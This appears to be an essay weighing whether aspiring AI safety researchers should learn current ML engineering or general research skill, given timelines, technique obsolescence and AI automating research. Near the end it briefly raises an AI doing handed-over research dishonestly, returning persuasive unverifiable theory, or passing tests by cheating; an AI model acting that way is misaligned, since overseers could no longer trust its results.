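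After ten years as an engineer, building databases and distributed systems among other things, Roman Leventov concluded, by contrast, that hands-on ML engineering is an inefficient way to prepare for theoretical alignment research. He argued that it teaches people through their own mistakes, whereas "Smart people learn from others' mistakes." He thought a theorist would get more from reading about how complex systems fail than from years of building them. He also thought many ML courses spend too long on simple networks, and he kept up with the field largely by listening to a podcast.

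Another commenter replied that engineering forces people to think concretely and lets them run experiments very quickly, "which makes it harder to be wrong." Leventov accepted that general engineering experience was useful and said he had meant ML engineering in particular. His own case is weak evidence, since he did his reading after years of practice and can't know how much he would have understood without that practice. Reading also works best where others have already made the mistakes and written them up. Engineers have been writing up their mistakes with databases for decades, but many of the ways a new AI model can mislead an experimenter are not yet in any book.

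The argument for learning both skills together is stronger for anyone who plans to do experiments. A simple experiment on a small model can take minutes. In one afternoon a learner can guess why the model fails at a task, predict what will happen if she rewords the question, find that she was wrong and think of another explanation. A biologist who has to wait weeks for cells to grow gets far fewer attempts at the same kind of reasoning. Olah thinks theoretical knowledge is necessary for taste but not enough. He warns against trying to find the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work, and recommends helping on someone else's project or doing short projects of one's own.

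If practice on current models is the quickest way to general skill, learners mostly don't have to choose between specialising and building general skill for the first several months. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2045 should both learn basic deep learning, reproduce a paper or two and then test a small idea of their own. Rogers-Smith makes a similar point about jobs, saying that the early steps towards lead and contributor roles are similar, so a learner can take them while she finds out which role suits her.

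The paths later teach different skills. Months of short experiments teach someone to find bugs and design tests, but they don't show her whether a question was worth a year's work. MATS says that Iterators can develop taste by running many experiments and following debates in their field, but that some will never lead a team. An engineer in a company may also have little time for her own questions. Rogers-Smith says that research engineers can gradually become leads, but they get less time for research than PhD students do. In academia, however, supervisors rarely put much effort into teaching good engineering.

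Rogers-Smith advises people who are undecided between research and engineering to aim for research first. Employers hiring engineers value research experience, provided it isn't too theoretical and the applicant eventually does enough engineering. Engineering experience helps less with PhD applications, because publications and reference letters decide most of them. Someone who spends a year using current models to answer research questions can therefore move into either field later, and has more options than someone who spends the year only on making code run faster.

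### How soon newcomers can be useful

Some people in the field think that newcomers greatly overestimate how much they have to learn. Nanda and Smith, who wrote a guide to the prerequisites for mechanistic interpretability, say that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". In an online discussion of career plans under short timelines, one commenter argued that newcomers also overestimate how many years they need. The commenter said that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, and that several highly respected senior researchers had only a few years of research experience, most of them with less mentoring than newcomers get now.

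The commenter conceded that the people who did well in their first year of AI safety generally had a background in ML or AI, so they had started learning earlier. Similarly, MATS produces quick results partly because it selects people who are nearly ready. Successful beginners are also easier to remember than those who left after a year without achieving anything. Still, these cases show that five years isn't a minimum for useful work. Ngo thinks that even a complete newcomer to AI governance could pick a narrow topic, such as how to detect secret data centres, and write something that advances the field within six months.

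Someone who already programs well would probably need six to twelve months to start doing useful work under supervision, and several more years to lead research. A beginner would need more time to learn to program.

If useful work starts that early, an early deadline also wastes less of a long training. Suppose a good programmer starts a five-year PhD on current models in January 2027, and AI takes over all AI research at the end of 2029. She never becomes a lead, but if her projects are useful from the start of 2028, she contributes for two years, about as long as someone who spent 2027 retraining as an engineer and then got a job. She would contribute much less in those two years if she followed Critch's advice and chose her projects only for what they taught her.

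## Whether today's techniques will still matter

The student and the engineer in that example get two useful years only if the models they study resemble the ones that matter at the end of 2029. The models probably would, because researchers would have only three years to invent a different method, show that it works and build the largest models with it. If transformative AI arrives in 2045 instead, they will have had 18 years.

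### The correlation argument

This link between the date and the method gives current-ML skill two advantages when timelines are short. A good programmer can learn it before the deadline, and it will still apply to the systems that matter. Both advantages shrink when timelines are long.

Conversely, if today's methods need only more computing power and data to produce transformative AI, it will probably come sooner than if someone first has to invent a new method. A researcher who sees that models keep improving as they get larger therefore has reason both to shorten her timelines and to expect current methods to matter.

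Suppose, as a rough guess, that there is a 10% chance each year that a new method replaces the core of today's methods, which is large transformers trained on huge amounts of data. The chance that this core is still in use after n years is then 0.9ⁿ, or 81% at the end of 2028, 59% at the end of 2031 and 21% at the end of 2041. Language research has replaced its core methods about twice in the past 15 years, which would suggest a rate slightly above 10%. Neural networks first displaced older statistical models, and transformers then displaced earlier neural networks.

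Few experts have estimated how the arrival date of AGI relates to whether it will use current techniques. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from before ChatGPT, gives some very uncertain guesses. Shah put the chance of AGI within two decades at about 50%, and the chance that it would come from essentially current techniques at 30–40%. If the second figure covers all possible futures, current techniques account for 60–80% of the scenarios in which AGI arrives within two decades; if it covers only those scenarios, new techniques account for most of them. On either reading, he thought AGI could well arrive within two decades and use techniques new to specialists in current methods.

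The argument fails if a new method suddenly replaces today's. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and a year later the company released BERT, a language model built on it. Within a few years most earlier techniques for processing language were irrelevant. If something similar happened in 2027, a specialist in today's models would have learned the wrong thing even if transformative AI arrived by 2031.

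AI itself makes replacement more likely by speeding up the search for new methods. Suppose Lifland and colleagues are right that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that methods are replaced proportionally faster. The yearly chance of replacement then rises from 10% to 17%, and the chance that today's core methods last until the end of 2031 falls from 59% to about 39%. In a software-only singularity, where ten years of progress take six months, those methods would have about a 35% chance of lasting through the six months.

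So the correlation argument is weakest in some of the scenarios that now make people expect an early date. It still holds for the systems that start the acceleration, so a researcher who wants to make those systems safe needs to understand today's methods. Someone who hopes to study their successors may have to learn new methods within months, if people can still contribute by then.

The argument would also fail if today's methods kept improving slowly for decades, because current-ML skill would then keep much of its value even under long timelines. In his essay for Forethought, Ord expects major changes in AI's core technologies by 2035, and thinks people who take long timelines seriously should be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world. He uses the past nine years as an example of how much can change, but the transformer has lasted for nearly all of that time, so a core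 method can survive a great deal of change around it.

### What specialists had to know from 2016 to 2026

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the field that gets computers to work with human language. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out while they were under way. The researchers described a change of method every few years. After an important paper, people rush to apply the new method to every task they can find. When the easy gains run out, they study its flaws and look for a better method until somebody eventually finds one.

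Skill with current techniques is most valuable while researchers are rushing to apply a new method. One researcher joked that sorting his publications by citations would put this kind of work at the top. Others had used such projects early in their careers as a hedge against riskier ones. But the gains don't last. Another researcher said that fine-tuning BERT for a new task would probably give high accuracy, and "That's the end." Finding out what is wrong with a method depends more on general research skill, because researchers have to work out for themselves which experiment to run.

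The table gives a rough account of what was new for a specialist in language models at four dates.

| Around | What a specialist had to know | What became of it by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time; vectors that represent single words; how to design a separate network for each task | Mostly lapsed, though the basic way of training networks carried over |
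| 2020 | Transformers; fine-tuning a general model such as BERT on labelled examples; PyTorch, a software library for ML | Transformers and PyTorch carried over; making a separate BERT for each task mostly lapsed |
| 2023 | Writing prompts; training models on people's ratings of their answers; cheap fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model | Many prompting tricks lapsed; the training methods carried over |
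| 2026 | Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark; testing models that use tools and work unaided for hours; checking code that AI has written | Too early to tell |

At all four dates, a specialist needed Python, linear algebra, probability and backpropagation. She also had to keep her test data separate from her training data, compare her method with a simple baseline, and check that a gain didn't come from a lucky random start. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* points learners to Python, PyTorch and an exercise in rebuilding GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. This suggests that some of what a specialist knew in 2019 is still useful.

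The losses were uneven. An expert on recurrent networks in 2016 had to relearn the central part of her subject within about three years. But someone who learned transformers in 2020 could probably still follow the code of an open model in 2026, although much of the work around the model had changed. A steady yearly rate of depreciation is therefore misleading, because a specialist's techniques may lose very little of their value for eight years and then most of it in two.

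Techniques can also come back. Companies now use reinforcement learning as a standard part of training language models. But when Lieberum considered a PhD on it in 2021, language models were drawing attention away from it, and a sceptic could reasonably have warned him that its methods would soon be obsolete. Neural networks took longer to come back. Some of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed blamed the networks' decline before 2011 on funders who wanted immediate results on standard tests.

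### Whether foundations last

The advice to learn foundations rests on the idea that mathematics and theory stay useful longer than particular techniques. Computer vision, which gets computers to interpret images, is a difficult case for this idea. In the 1970s researchers worked out how light from a scene forms an image. In the 1980s many of them treated vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, probability, control theory and optimisation. By the end of the 1990s they had largely completed the geometric analysis, but computers were still bad at recognising objects. In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. Many of the older techniques now have almost no influence on the field.

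In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes this as part of a pattern. He argues that researchers try to build their own understanding of a problem into AI, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually levels off. The breakthrough then comes from a general method, search or learning, that can use far more computing power. In computer vision, for example, he writes that researchers once looked for edges, simple solid shapes or distinctive points in an image, but "today all this is discarded."

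His other examples are similar. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later displaced them too, so even the researchers who had used statistical models had to learn new methods.

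Sutton is writing about what to build into a machine rather than what a person should know, so his argument doesn't show that a newcomer should skip theory and learn to train large models. A researcher needs to understand statistics to tell whether a larger model is really better, even if nobody programs statistics into the model. His claim also depends on computing power growing massively, which he says happens over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. If only one project remains before the deadline, building in human knowledge may still be the best choice.

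The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training method and label the examples. Brooks described a network trained for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph sign. He argued that collecting enough images to fix this would be another way of building in human knowledge.

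Brooks also expected the cost of computing to make Sutton's approach unsustainable, and so far he has been wrong about that. His point about where people put their effort has held up better. The table above includes a good deal of human judgement about what to train a model on and how to test it. Skill in designing data and training can therefore be valuable to a learner, even though the tasks that call for it keep changing.

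Anna Rogers (2026) separates a "hard" reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Even the soft reading gives reason to doubt the value of spending decades perfecting a theory of one domain, but it gives less reason to doubt the value of knowing how to do research. There is some evidence that vision researchers changed their approach. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) used language models to analyse 20 years of titles and abstracts from a leading vision conference, and found a clear trend towards general learning methods and greater computing power. Titles and abstracts show what researchers chose to work on, but not how much of their earlier training they still used.

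The vision case therefore counts much more against knowledge tied to one approach than against general research competence. Knowledge of the geometry of images lost much of its importance when the approach built on it did. The ability to design a good test, which is part of general competence, held its value better. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the 2012 contest, appeared in 2009 and outlasted the methods that won its first two contests. But tests now become outdated faster, so someone who can build a good one will probably have to do it repeatedly. The language researchers recalled spending about 20 years improving programs that label nouns and verbs, whereas models now master many new tests within a few years or even months.

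Even the displaced mathematics stayed useful for a long time. A student who learned the geometry of vision in 1985 had 27 years before AlexNet, far longer than the expert on recurrent networks had after 2016. A foundation that lasts 27 years is long enough for someone with a deadline in the 2030s.

### Evidence from careers outside AI

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), the economists Deming and Noray measured how quickly technical skills go out of date in ordinary jobs. They compared nearly 23 million job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 of the 2019 advertisements and was either absent or 20 times rarer in 2007. Among advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs, 47% asked for at least one new skill, against less than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the computer and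 mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Employers added requirements much more often than they dropped them.

Their model of a career is simple. A worker leaves school with skill H, learns an amount a each year, and loses a share d of her skill to obsolescence each year. Her earnings in year t are proportional to

(H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − d)^(t − 1).

Suppose H is 10 and a is 2. By year six, after five years of work, she has learned as much on the job as she did at school. Her skill is then worth about 15.5 if d is 5%, but only about 8.9 if d is 15%, which is less than the 10 she started with.

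Deming and Noray used survey data from 2009 to 2017 to compare American graduates of different ages. Those with degrees in computer science or engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and 33% more by age 50. The premium for degrees in the life, physical and social sciences grew with age, but most other graduates never fully caught up with those in computer science and engineering. Their 2018 working paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, reported that the computer science and engineering premium fell much faster, by more than half in the first ten years, but the milder published figures are the better ones to use.

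If influence on AI behaved like pay, these results would support a weaker version of the common rule. Technical training has its biggest advantage at the start of a career, the period that matters most if timelines are short. The advantage shrinks over a longer career, but on average it doesn't reverse. Among graduates who scored one standard deviation above average on an aptitude test, the group most like future researchers, the advantage of a technical degree had disappeared by age 34.

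However, pay is a poor measure of influence, and few of these graduates were researchers. The fall in the premium also came from the jobs people held. Graduates with technical degrees who worked in other fields saw their relative earnings grow, which is hard to explain if the degree had become outdated. Many moved into management, where a technical background may have helped.

People can also replace an obsolete skill. Deming and Noray cite a study of programmers who specialised in Adobe Flash, a web animation tool, after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for Flash fell quickly, but the programmers' wages didn't suffer because they soon learned other tools. If an ML specialist can do the same, she will need months to retrain when techniques change, but much of what she learned before will still be useful.

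*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, a study of mathematicians by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, compares how well specialists and generalists do when a field speeds up, and its result isn't what the common rule would suggest. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a large body of mathematics that it had kept from the outside world suddenly became available. Soviet researchers were further ahead in some subfields than in others. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet colleague told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

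The study followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields before the Soviet collapse, while generalists had spread their papers widely. The study measured output by counting papers, giving more weight to those cited often. In the subfields that changed least, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to generalists'. In the subfields that changed most, specialists did about 83% better relative to generalists than they did in the subfields that changed least, which works out to a gain of roughly 43% over generalists (0.78 × 1.83).

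The paper's explanation is that specialists can absorb new results faster and see where they fit, while generalists struggle to keep up in several areas at once. Specialists in the fast-moving subfields also gained collaborators. The pattern held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs probably doesn't explain it.

This finding is evidence against the view that rapid change always favours breadth. But the study's generalists had published in several branches of mathematics, and its specialists were already trained researchers who could choose problems and judge proofs. So the study compares two ways of using general research competence, and can't show whether a beginner should acquire that competence first.

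Whether specialists benefit from a change in their field also depends on the kind of change. Soviet mathematics gave specialists more to build on because it added new results without making the old ones false. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists might lose their advantage in a scientific revolution, when the foundations of a field change. In AI, a better way to train transformers gives a transformer specialist more to work with, but AlexNet made the knowledge of many experts in older vision methods less useful. Over the next two or three years, most changes will probably help specialists, unless AI greatly speeds up the invention of new methods. Over 20 years, a specialist should expect at least one change that makes their expertise less useful.

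Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, also studied the Soviet collapse and found that research teams grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strongest than in other subfields. This fits the idea that when there is more to know, each person can master a smaller share of it and gains more from working with others. A researcher in a fast-moving field may therefore not need to master both kinds of skill. A good statistician who can't train a large model can work with someone who can, as long as she knows enough about the model to notice when the results don't make sense.

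## Which research skills AI takes over first

The statistician's collaborator could now be an AI system, which complicates the common rule. If transformative AI comes soon, AI will probably do most research engineering even sooner, so the skill the rule recommends may be the first to lose its value. A student who expects AI to take over all AI research at the end of 2029 might spend half of 2027 learning to write training code, then find in 2028 that nobody needs her to write it.

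How much this matters depends on which parts of the work AI can already do, and on how long people will keep the rest.

### Writing code and running experiments

AI has taken over more of coding than of any other research skill. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. One employee had written no code for about five months. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their quality. Staff disagree about the quality, but many think Claude's code is now about as good as human code.

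Anthropic also tests how well each new model runs experiments. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People and models started from the same code, so their results can be compared. Real training runs would speed up by far less than 52 times, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

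The best-known independent measure is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays experts to do tasks in software, ML and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. That length was about four minutes for the best Claude model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. By May 2026 Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, though METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

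A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 12 hours of a researcher's work. The experts METR timed were new to each project, as a contractor would be, and someone who knew the project would have been faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Longer tasks also aren't always harder for AI, according to Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked.

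In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

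AI agents do less well in real research work than benchmarks suggest. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI measured how well agents performed in its own research. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a trained model. AI may therefore take over some of the hardest engineering after routine research work, even though it is taking over engineering as a whole first.

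The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. By his figures, the horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He discusses the objection that real work includes impossible tasks. If more than one task in five were impossible, no agent could succeed 80% of the time. But impossible tasks probably don't explain the whole gap, since the agents also failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

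A researcher who understands current models is still useful, at least for finding out why an agent failed, but much of her value no longer comes from writing code.

### Choosing questions and judging results

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. But people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

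METR's November tests included two that come closer to research judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is ordinary work for an AI safety researcher, and it is also a fair test of general research skill, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a result could mislead.

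Newsroom America explains why judgement lags. Companies have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as it is for a new research direction. This fits Epoch AI's finding that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, which came mostly from programming and mathematics.

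People learn taste slowly for much the same reason, and a company training a model to choose projects has to wait just as long for each result. But the company can use the records of every project its staff have run, which is far more than one person could learn from.

### Why the remaining skills gain value

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts take up a larger share of the time, so skill at them is worth more. Suppose a research project takes 20 working days: 12 to write the code and run the experiments, five to check and interpret the results, and three to choose the question and plan. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project still takes 9.2 days, so the researcher completes a little over twice as many projects.

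The table shows how many more projects she could finish if she became twice as fast at one part of the work.

| Part she becomes twice as fast at | Without AI | AI speeds up coding and running tenfold | AI also speeds up checking tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding and running experiments | 43% more | 7% more | 15% more |
| Checking and interpreting results | 14% more | 37% more | 6% more |
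| Choosing the question and planning | 8% more | 19% more | 47% more |

Without AI, she gains most from practising coding. Once AI does most of the coding, she gains most from getting better at checking results, until AI speeds that up too. Getting faster at choosing questions is worth about six times as much in the last column as in the first. If AI then learned to choose questions better than she could, all these gains would disappear because the laboratory would no longer need her.

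Anthropic has noticed the same effect, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, where the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude review code too, but estimates that these reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its employees also have far more ideas for projects than the company can pursue.

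Estimates of how much Anthropic gains from AI shrink as the measure gets closer to the final result. Engineers add eight times as much code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving overall about twice as fast as before. Bottlenecks would produce this pattern, but the numbers measure different things, and some are unreliable. Anthropic expects that the true gain for staff was somewhat below four times. In May, METR reviewed the company's previous risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

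More code can also mean that people write code they would once have skipped. A reader of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if programmers spend half their time on other tasks, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, then even instant coding can at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise suggests that they have started writing code that needs less thought or is worth less. Another reader said that AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

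Taste is worth most when testing is expensive. A researcher who can test all ten of her ideas by Friday doesn't need to guess which is best, so easier experiments don't always make taste more valuable. AI saves researchers' time on an experiment, but the computing power still costs money. Someone working with small models may be able to try everything, while someone deciding what to include in a company's next big training run has to choose.

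The gains also go mainly to people who already have the scarce skill. A beginner who starts in January 2027 and needs five years to become a research lead will be ready in 2032, when AI may have good research taste too. The employers Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer junior technical staff, which would make it harder for a beginner to become a lead. In the meantime, she could be useful by checking agents' work. She would need to know current models well enough to suspect, for instance, that an agent has tested a model on that model's training data, and enough statistics to tell when a gain could be due to chance. This work requires both knowledge of current machine learning and general research skill, but she wouldn't need to write code quickly.

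### Whether models can learn taste

Anthropic thinks AI might not remain bad at research taste, which makes the last column of the table a weaker reason to invest in taste. Models once couldn't explain why a joke is funny or solve linguistic riddles, but they later became good at both, and research taste might follow the same course.

Anthropic tested part of this using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed several models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's proposal 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's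 best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The 64% result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when they chose badly. In a second set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% are the model's success rates on weak and strong decisions, more than about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be weak for the model to beat them overall. The improvement between models is better evidence, since all of them faced the same 129 moments.

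In another experiment, agents powered by Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or some $22 an hour. They came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

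However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. A large part of research judgement in AI safety is deciding whether a good score on a small model is evidence about a large one. Researchers can usually find out whether an idea for training a model faster works, but nobody can yet test directly whether a safety method would keep working on a much more capable model. AI will therefore probably take longer to learn which safety projects are worth doing than which changes make a model score higher.

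Both experiments are evidence that AI is learning the judgement a researcher uses from hour to hour. Neither involved choosing a question worth a year's work, and the models did badly on METR's request for useful evaluations, which is closer to that kind of choice. People also seem to learn the hour-to-hour judgement first. AI's bad taste now doesn't mean that taste is safe for 20 years, but a rise of 13 percentage points on one test in five months is too little to say whether AI will have good taste in 2028 or 2035.

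AI could speed up research a great deal even if it lacks research taste. Anthropic points out that people who spend most of their time setting direction can each steer much more work. A few good research leads might then do what a large team does now. Those leads would be very valuable, but there might not be many such jobs for newcomers.

### Learning with AI's help

If people will mostly be checking and directing AI, a beginner might let AI write her code from the start. In an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how this affects learning (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, two short tasks using a Python library they didn't know. A random half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

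The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Using AI saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write the code or fix their errors mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain things, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. But people chose how to use it, and programmers who were more curious or more able may have asked more questions. The experiment also covered only one library and tested people straight afterwards, so it didn't measure how much they would have known after a year.

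*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they couldn't. The paper doesn't attribute the difference to AI, because exams and assignments also differ in format, timing and stakes.

The debugging result is the most worrying for a future researcher. To direct agents, she has to notice when something has gone wrong and work out why, and the programmers who relied on AI learned this least well. Even experienced people can lose track. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

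A beginner should probably train her first few small models and find her own bugs without letting AI write the code, though she can ask it to explain what she doesn't understand. This may take her a few extra weeks. After that, she can hand routine coding to an AI agent and use the time for more experiments, writing down what she expects before the agent runs each one. If she runs three times as many experiments in a year, she gets three times as much practice at predicting results. AI might then shorten the years it takes to build general research competence as well as the months it takes to learn current machine learning, but nobody seems to have measured this.

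### Leaving unfinished research to AI

AI that can do research might also finish work that people won't have time to complete. Agent foundations, for example, is a mathematical field that studies how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions, and any practical use may be decades away. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even hopelessly incomplete work in such a field is worth doing in the years or months before AI can take over the research, because AI could then continue it. Even a partial agenda would make it easier for people to direct AI towards the field's questions, and they would rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

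A reader, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of this research, probably by a factor of 10. He wrote that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is better than giving it nothing, but writing it takes time away from work on the safety of existing models or on policy. He added that the theory might be misguided, and that passing it on could entrench bad ideas. He also suspected that theorists might like the argument because it lets them carry on with what they were already doing.

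The factor of 10 is a guess, but it helps show when Nesov's argument matters. Suppose a line of theory is worth 100 units if people have time to finish it, and 10 if they have to hand it to AI unfinished. Someone who gives short timelines a 50% chance should value it at 55, compared with 50 if unfinished work were worthless, so the possibility of handing it over hardly affects her decision. Someone who gives them a 90% chance should value it at 19 instead of 10. That is nearly double, but still low, and she would need a strong reason to prefer theory to work on current models.

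AI also might not take up the work at all. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that AI companies will decide what their agents study, so the agents won't pursue research directions that the companies' leaders don't respect. The commenter concluded that researchers should worry more about credibility and about agreeing on why their work would help. Another replied that outsiders could use the companies' public models, as they do now, and should learn how to get good research out of them. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own projects once AI could do research. Others asked how anyone could trust the AI to do the work honestly.

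Trust is the most serious of these problems, because theoretical work is often hard to check. One commenter thought that before handing research over to AI, people most need a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it could work. Without a way to verify it, an AI could return a long and persuasive theory that nobody could judge. The commenter who stressed credibility also suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy, and preparing to supervise agents while they are good at carrying out research but bad at managing it.

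Nesov's argument helps people who can already write a good research agenda more than it helps someone deciding what to learn. If AI takes over research at the end of 2029, a student who began five years of training in theory in 2027 may not yet have an agenda to leave behind. She could leave something smaller, such as a clear account of a failed experiment or a test an AI's answer would have to pass. She could learn to write these within a year or two, but she would need to know enough about current models to choose a test they couldn't pass by cheating.

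## Which scenarios deserve more weight

A student who starts five years of training in 2027 should weigh each scenario by both its probability and her leverage, which is how much her work could change the outcome. She will get less done if AI takes over research at the end of 2029 than if it takes over in 2040, but the earlier date may still deserve more weight. Suppose she gives the early date a 20% chance and the late one 80%, but could do five times as much good in the early case. Planning for the early date is then worth 5 × 0.2 = 1, against 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the late one.

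### Reasons to favour early dates

If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, estimated this effect in a 2023 comment on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. He thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, and would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. On that basis, he valued a year of work now at 3 to 10 times a year of work a decade later. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the top of his range would require faster growth.

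Lawsen replied that some work is more valuable when done later. People working just before AGI will know much more about what it will be like, and research leads may become more useful as a field fills up with newcomers who need direction. He also pointed out that a PhD mostly replaces the most junior years of a job, which are usually the least productive, rather than delaying a whole career by several years.

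The near future is also easier to predict. If transformative AI comes in 2028, researchers can make a good guess at which companies will build it and how. This argument supports learning current machine learning more than it supports hurrying in general, because people can become good experimenters without knowing who will lead the field in 2040.

Early arrival may also be more dangerous, since companies and governments would have had less time to prepare. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, notes that people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early dates. But people who think early AI would almost certainly end in disaster have reason to give later dates more weight, as one of Lieberum's readers pointed out in 2021. In both cases, work matters most where the outcome is in doubt. A little more work may make a difference when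 the chance of success is 50%, but will make hardly any when it is 2% or 98%.

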